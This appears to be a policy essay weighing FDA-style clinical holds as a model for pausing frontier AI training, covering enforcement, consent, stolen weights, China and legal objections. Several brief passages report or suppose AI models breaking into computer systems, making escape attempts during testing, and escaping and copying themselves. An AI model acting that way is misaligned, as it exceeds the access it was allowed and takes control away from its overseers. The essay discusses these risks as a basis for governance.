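In August the finished N-5 completes 3,700 tests without an attempt, enough to meet the second condition at the same confidence level. Inspectors confirm that the weights are secure, and on 18 August the regulator lifts the rest of the hold. The hold has delayed N-5's training with code by 12 weeks, and the idle chips have cost about $80 million. N-6 is up to 24 weeks late. Northfield still can't prove that N-6 will be aligned, so its approved plan requires it to stop and repeat the tests before each new stage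 of reinforcement learning.

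## Where does the comparison with drug trials break down?

Northfield's hold went fairly smoothly because everyone knew which model was on hold, who was responsible for it and what to test. Drug regulators can usually count on having this information, but in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell doubted that AI regulators could.

### What the FDA's power depends on

One argument is that drug companies test so thoroughly because the FDA wants stronger evidence before a launch than they would want for themselves. They therefore run more tests, and run them the way the agency prefers. Most of the cost of regulation comes from these tests, not from the agency's decision.

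Carpenter and Ezell think this works because of several conditions:

- The regulator can identify the product, which for a drug is the molecule.
- It knows who the companies are, partly because they have to claim patents to protect their drugs.
- Researchers know which harms to look for and can estimate how likely they are.
- Trials are hard to hide, because sponsors register them with the FDA and run them in hospitals and clinics.
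- Secret sales are difficult too, since insurers pay only for recognised treatments.
- The industry is small enough to watch, and doctors and other professionals help enforce its standards.

They suspected that frontier AI did not yet meet these conditions, though they did not claim that regulation was impossible. They saw the greatest obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Their objections concerned approval regulation in general, and some are weaker against a hold, where officials judge only one company's next step.

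### Risks to people who never agreed

Trial volunteers can refuse to take part or withdraw, but the people an escaped or stolen model might harm have no such choice. They may not know they are exposed, so they can't report early warning signs as a patient would.

The FDA oversees some products that could harm people who never take them, such as a live-virus vaccine that might spread beyond the person who received it. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs for such products.

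Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, the people put at risk by frontier AI training haven't consented. An AI regulator would therefore be deciding how much risk strangers should bear so that a company and its customers could gain. That is a political question, so Congress should set the standard in law and leave officials to apply it. The lack of consent doesn't weaken the case for a hold, since governments regulate nuclear power stations largely because the neighbours haven't agreed to the risk.

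### A product that keeps changing

A drug molecule is the same in every trial, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI model changes whenever its developer trains it, and customers can change it further by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new software. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model becomes a new product and how far a finding about one version applies to another.

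An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises many state and federal proposals for treating AI as a static, uniform technology. CSIS reports that US states and other countries disagree on key definitions, and that such details have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

Some medicines also vary from batch to batch. Juno had to make each batch of JCAR015 from the patient's own cells, so no two were identical. The FDA regulates such treatments partly by examining how the company makes them, and an AI regulator could likewise examine training methods.

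A training hold avoids most of the problem of defining a product, because officials would name a specific company, run and checkpoint. The problem returns if a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then modify the model, often without the expertise or money to test the result, and a hold on the original developer would not apply to the modified versions.

### Harms without known odds

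Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver. They can measure the damage, estimate how likely it is, and know what it can lead to. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. AI may be even harder to assess, because some of its harms may be ones that no one has thought of.

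They also warn against assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming has the same weakness, because testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined.

A recent discovery shows how hard it is to write a complete list of abilities to test for. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. A test of whether a model can break into a practice network probably wouldn't have revealed this ability.

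If officials know what the harm would be, they can calculate the probability at which a hold becomes worthwhile, even without knowing how likely the harm is, but they can't do this for a harm nobody has thought of.

The FDA also faces unknown risks whenever a new kind of drug is first given to people. Trials limit the danger by starting with a few people and a low dose. TGN1412 caused organ failure that the monkey studies hadn't predicted, but it injured only six people, and doctors could see at once that something was wrong. AI developers can also proceed in small steps, but that protects the public only if the first unexpected failure is small and visible. A failure in which a model escaped and copied itself might be neither, which seriously weakens the comparison.

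Carpenter and Ezell argue that being able to imagine the end of the world is not enough to justify the most restrictive response, which is to stop everything. Regulators should also consider how people would probably react to the danger.

### A stopped run leaves a working copy

After a training run stops, the checkpoint still works, so employees could go on using it and thieves could copy it. When a patient stops taking a pill, by contrast, the body usually clears the drug. Carpenter and Ezell also see little risk that anyone will seize a drug that failed in trials for another use.

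A hold order could deal with much of this by covering storage as well as training. When the FDA makes an IND inactive, the sponsor has to return or dispose of the remaining drug. An AI regulator could require the developer to keep a dangerous checkpoint offline, split the decryption keys among several people and log every use. In an extreme case it could order the developer to delete the weights, though inspectors couldn't be certain that no copy survived.

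A regulator's order could not recover a stolen checkpoint. For that reason, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether regulators should require approval for a large training run, or for the data centre itself, before anyone deploys the model. The FDA has a similar problem with gene therapies, which often can't be reversed after the first dose. It can protect patients by reviewing the treatment before that dose, and the equivalent for AI is to review the developer's security before training starts.

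### Why drug companies cooperate

A sponsor that ignores a clinical hold will soon need the FDA's approval. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, partly because patents expire. Even a profitable company therefore wants to stay on good terms with the FDA, since a good reputation can make its next approval more likely and faster.

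The FDA has less influence over a company after approving its drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised to run further studies after approval. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments and submitted another eight for review.

An AI developer doesn't need approval. Amodei relies partly on competition for staff to spread good practice. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it probably wouldn't persuade a company to stop a valuable training run.

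Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical of voluntary oversight. In response to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, he argues that banks have them only because the government requires it. Without that requirement, he expects something more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also thinks that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the AI company staff they work beside will eventually apply for jobs there, a temptation that government inspectors would also face.

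Karpf was writing in September. By the end of November, Amodei had called for legislation, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen.

The FDA has much more leverage over drug companies than regulators have over AI developers today, but Congress could remove most of this difference by requiring developers to file with a regulator before every large training run. Like drug companies, AI companies depend on a stream of new products, and they replace their models far more often than drug companies launch drugs. A developer would therefore be dealing with the same officials again within months.

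### Rival countries, and trials that move abroad

If the FDA stops a trial, a competitor may reach the market first. That hurts the sponsor, but it seldom gives another country a military advantage. AI might. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued in August that a regulatory agency for AI would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

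Drug regulators have some experience with research moving abroad. In June 2026, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* warned that early trials were leaving the country, especially for China and Australia. Congress created the foundation to support the FDA's work, but a biotechnology trade group paid for the meeting that led to the report, so the report may lean towards the industry's view.

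In 2025, Chinese companies started 32% of the world's industry-sponsored trials, up from 1% in 2009, and US companies started 35%. China's drug regulator grew from 200 reviewers in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024, while the FDA has recently lost about a fifth of its workforce.

Most of China's growth in clinical trials seems to come from its own companies rather than from American companies escaping the FDA. Chinese companies started 77% of the trials in China last year, while US companies started only 11%. The Chinese companies ran 88% of their trials exclusively at home. Looser American rules would not have prevented China from building its own industry.

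The growth of trials in Australia is better evidence that companies avoid slow regulation. The number of Phase 1 cancer trials started there each year rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, and small North American companies sponsored most of them. The Reagan-Udall Foundation attributes Australia's appeal partly to more centralised ethics review and to a notification system that needs less paperwork than an IND. None of this shows how many companies chose Australia because they feared a hold.

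Drug regulation therefore faces rivalry too, but the FDA has a protection that an AI regulator would lack. A company can test its drug in Australia or China, but it still needs the FDA's approval to sell it to Americans. The Reagan-Udall Foundation cites a projection that Chinese companies will account for 35% of FDA approvals by 2040. A Chinese developer could train a dangerous model without an American regulator's approval, and the model could harm Americans even if nobody sold it in the United States. Moving a drug trial abroad also moves the risk to participants abroad, whereas moving a training run may not make anyone at home safer.

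How much a hold would reduce the American lead over China depends on its length and how many companies it covers. If the lead is six to 12 months, the most that Amodei usually expects, a 12-week hold on all the leading American companies would use up roughly a quarter to a half of it. A hold as long as fedratinib's would last several times longer than the lead itself. Stopping one company while the others continued would reduce the lead much less.

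International agreement would help, and Carpenter and Ezell think it matters far more for AI than for drugs, because the harm could spread so widely. They also describe an encouraging precedent in which European drug regulators, who used to demand weaker evidence than the FDA, moved towards the American standard. Kahn notes that some of China's AI rules, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. But those rules wouldn't slow a training run.

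Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. A hotline would not commit either country to stop dangerous training. Until they agree to do that, competition will limit how long an American hold can reasonably last.

### What 30 days means

A delay of a given length would take up a larger share of an AI model's life than of a drug's development. A drug takes an average of nine years to get from its first human trial to an application for marketing approval, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, and a 30-day review is about 1% of that. AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing approval before release. Thirty days would be 7% to 10% of that time. A hold of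 111 days, the median among the fiscal 2013 holds that the FDA lifted within a year, would be 24% to 37%.

A drug company would barely notice a six-week delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" for Anthropic, as Lotz reports.

Regulators could also act too slowly to catch the danger. In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If a regulator took the FDA's full 30 days to explain a hold, the developer might have moved on to another model by then.

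AI developers can produce evidence faster than drug companies can. They can train two copies of a model and compare them within weeks, whereas more money would not have shortened Vanda's nine-month dog study.

The number of companies is also manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would need a tiny fraction of that number, although it would have to pay its examiners much better. With enough staff and shorter deadlines, the regulator could fix most of the speed problem.

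### What Carpenter and Ezell would keep

The FDA gained its present powers gradually. A 1902 law introduced something like prior approval for the first vaccines, but under the 1906 law on other drugs, the government could only inspect products and remove them once they were on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it required proof that drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell attribute these changes to advances in pharmacology and statistics, combined with particular crises.

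They think AI regulation could develop in a similar way, with governments starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and using the results to improve their definitions and tests. They also think cloud companies might notice unreported training.

Better tests might also allow earlier decisions. The FDA now approves many drugs using surrogate end points, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. For example, it may accept evidence that a tumour has shrunk without waiting to see whether patients live longer. AI researchers might likewise find early signs in a checkpoint that predict dangerous behaviour later, though they would first need enough cases to show that the signs were reliable.

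Some of this learning has begun since 2024 through the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but METR's experience shows that experts can have good access and still be unsure what the evidence means.

Carpenter and Ezell recognise that the main weakness of learning gradually is that the most severe harms may be hard to recover from. The 1938 drug law was passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and a government can't sensibly wait for a comparable AI disaster. But if it combined light filing rules with a power to stop training runs, officials could learn from every filing and still act if one alarmed them.

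### The cost of delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that excessive caution also kills people. It cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers (a group of heart drugs) and related medicines caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved drug harms someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for approval. Delaying a general-purpose model could slow medical diagnosis, drug discovery and cyber defence all at once.

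Blame can bias decisions about holds as much as decisions about approvals. Officials probably risk their jobs more by letting a dangerous run continue than by stopping a harmless one. To counter this bias, Congress could require the regulator to publish an estimate of how much each hold would harm the public.

The examples are less convincing because they concern treatments that patients couldn't get. During a training hold, hospitals could keep using the current model and would lose only the improvement the next one might bring. The essay also contrasts the short life of AI models with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. Developers spend most of those years on discovery and testing, not waiting for an official's decision.

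### Sacks, Amodei and regulatory capture

Sacks's main charge is regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to adopt rules that suit it and burden its competitors. In August he called Amodei's approach "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in the US, and predicted long queues for model tests.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the former czar told the two companies they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But he opposed suspending antitrust law to let companies coordinate, saying this would let them form a cartel. He also rejected any approval process that would replace product liability.

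After Amodei's November essay, Sacks objected in writing that large laboratories could absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn. Many of the rules it supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. Kahn largely agrees with Amodei. He writes that large restaurant chains may find it easier to comply with food safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

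A hold limited to frontier training would not affect most small custom models, so Sacks's November objection is a weak argument against it. The hold would be more likely to hurt a well-funded newcomer that has almost caught up, which would have to set up a compliance department while training its first frontier model. The government could reduce that burden by paying for tests and evaluators. Exempting smaller models also has risks. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise.

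Some people who want regulation distrust Anthropic's version of it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit his company. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, likewise thinks slowing down may be a sincere aim but would also give the leading laboratories a strategic benefit. Their suspicion is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. But a hold would also bind Anthropic, and the company might have been among the first put on hold after its models' break-ins this summer.

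A government hold avoids Sacks's cartel problem because companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves to stop. It could also work alongside liability. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval often coexists with other regulation. From 9 December, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people won't have to prove that the developer was careless. Strict liability should encourage caution, but courts award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

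### Political misuse

An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that any agency with the power to vet models would punish companies the government disliked. Its main example is the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, which it calls seemingly arbitrary.

The Cato Institute thinks FDA-style approval is a bad way to govern AI, but it considers the FDA's process better in some ways than what the White House did. The FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks, companies get due process and some predictability, and Congress provides oversight. Cato wants Congress to set clear limits on what officials can do.

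A law with published grounds, written reasons and a right of appeal would partly answer this objection. But with only about five companies to oversee, an official could still single one out by writing a general rule that affected only that company. Outsiders would be more likely to notice this if the regulator had to show that it had applied the same test to every developer with a similar model.

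### Does the First Amendment protect training?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that because AI models produce text and images, requiring approval for them resembles a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. US courts rarely allow prior restraints.

This argument needs an extra step to cover training, because a model in training isn't yet addressing the public. A developer could argue that a model's output depends on training as a newspaper depends on paper and ink. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, so the government can't always avoid the First Amendment by regulating the materials of speech. Some lower courts have also treated computer source code as speech.

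The Supreme Court does, however, let the government regulate conduct for important reasons unrelated to suppressing expression, even if the rule incidentally limits some speech. A hold would probably qualify if it were imposed because the model's weights were easy to steal or because the model had attacked real computers. A hold imposed because the model gave dangerous answers about biology would be easier to challenge, since the regulator would be objecting to the content. One imposed to punish a company for its political views would be the easiest to challenge.

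The law is unsettled, but the argument seems unlikely to rule out every training hold. Still, it gives Congress a reason to base holds on security and behaviour wherever it can.

### Which differences can better design fix?

| Difference from drug trials | What design could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear the risk | Set an acceptable level of risk in law | They still can't consent or withdraw |
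| The model keeps changing | Name a run and a checkpoint, and repeat the tests | Modified copies of published weights |
| Some harms have no known probability | Use small steps, sealed environments and wider tests | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Weights outlast the run | Secure them before training and during a hold | Copies already stolen |
| Developers don't need approval | Require a filing before each large run | Developers abroad, and hidden runs |
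| A rival state may take the lead | Keep holds short and narrow, and seek agreements | Rivals that refuse to stop |
| AI moves in weeks | Review plans early, with shorter deadlines and more staff | Some problems that take months to solve |

Congress could largely fix the problems of definition, cooperation and speed, and good security would reduce much of the risk from stored weights. The lack of consent calls for a stricter public standard, but a hold can still work without consent.

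Unknown harms and foreign rivals would remain difficult even under a well-designed law, and they call for opposite responses. A regulator that didn't understand a danger would want to keep a training run on hold until researchers did, which might take years. But if a foreign rival were six months behind, the regulator would be under pressure to let it resume much sooner.
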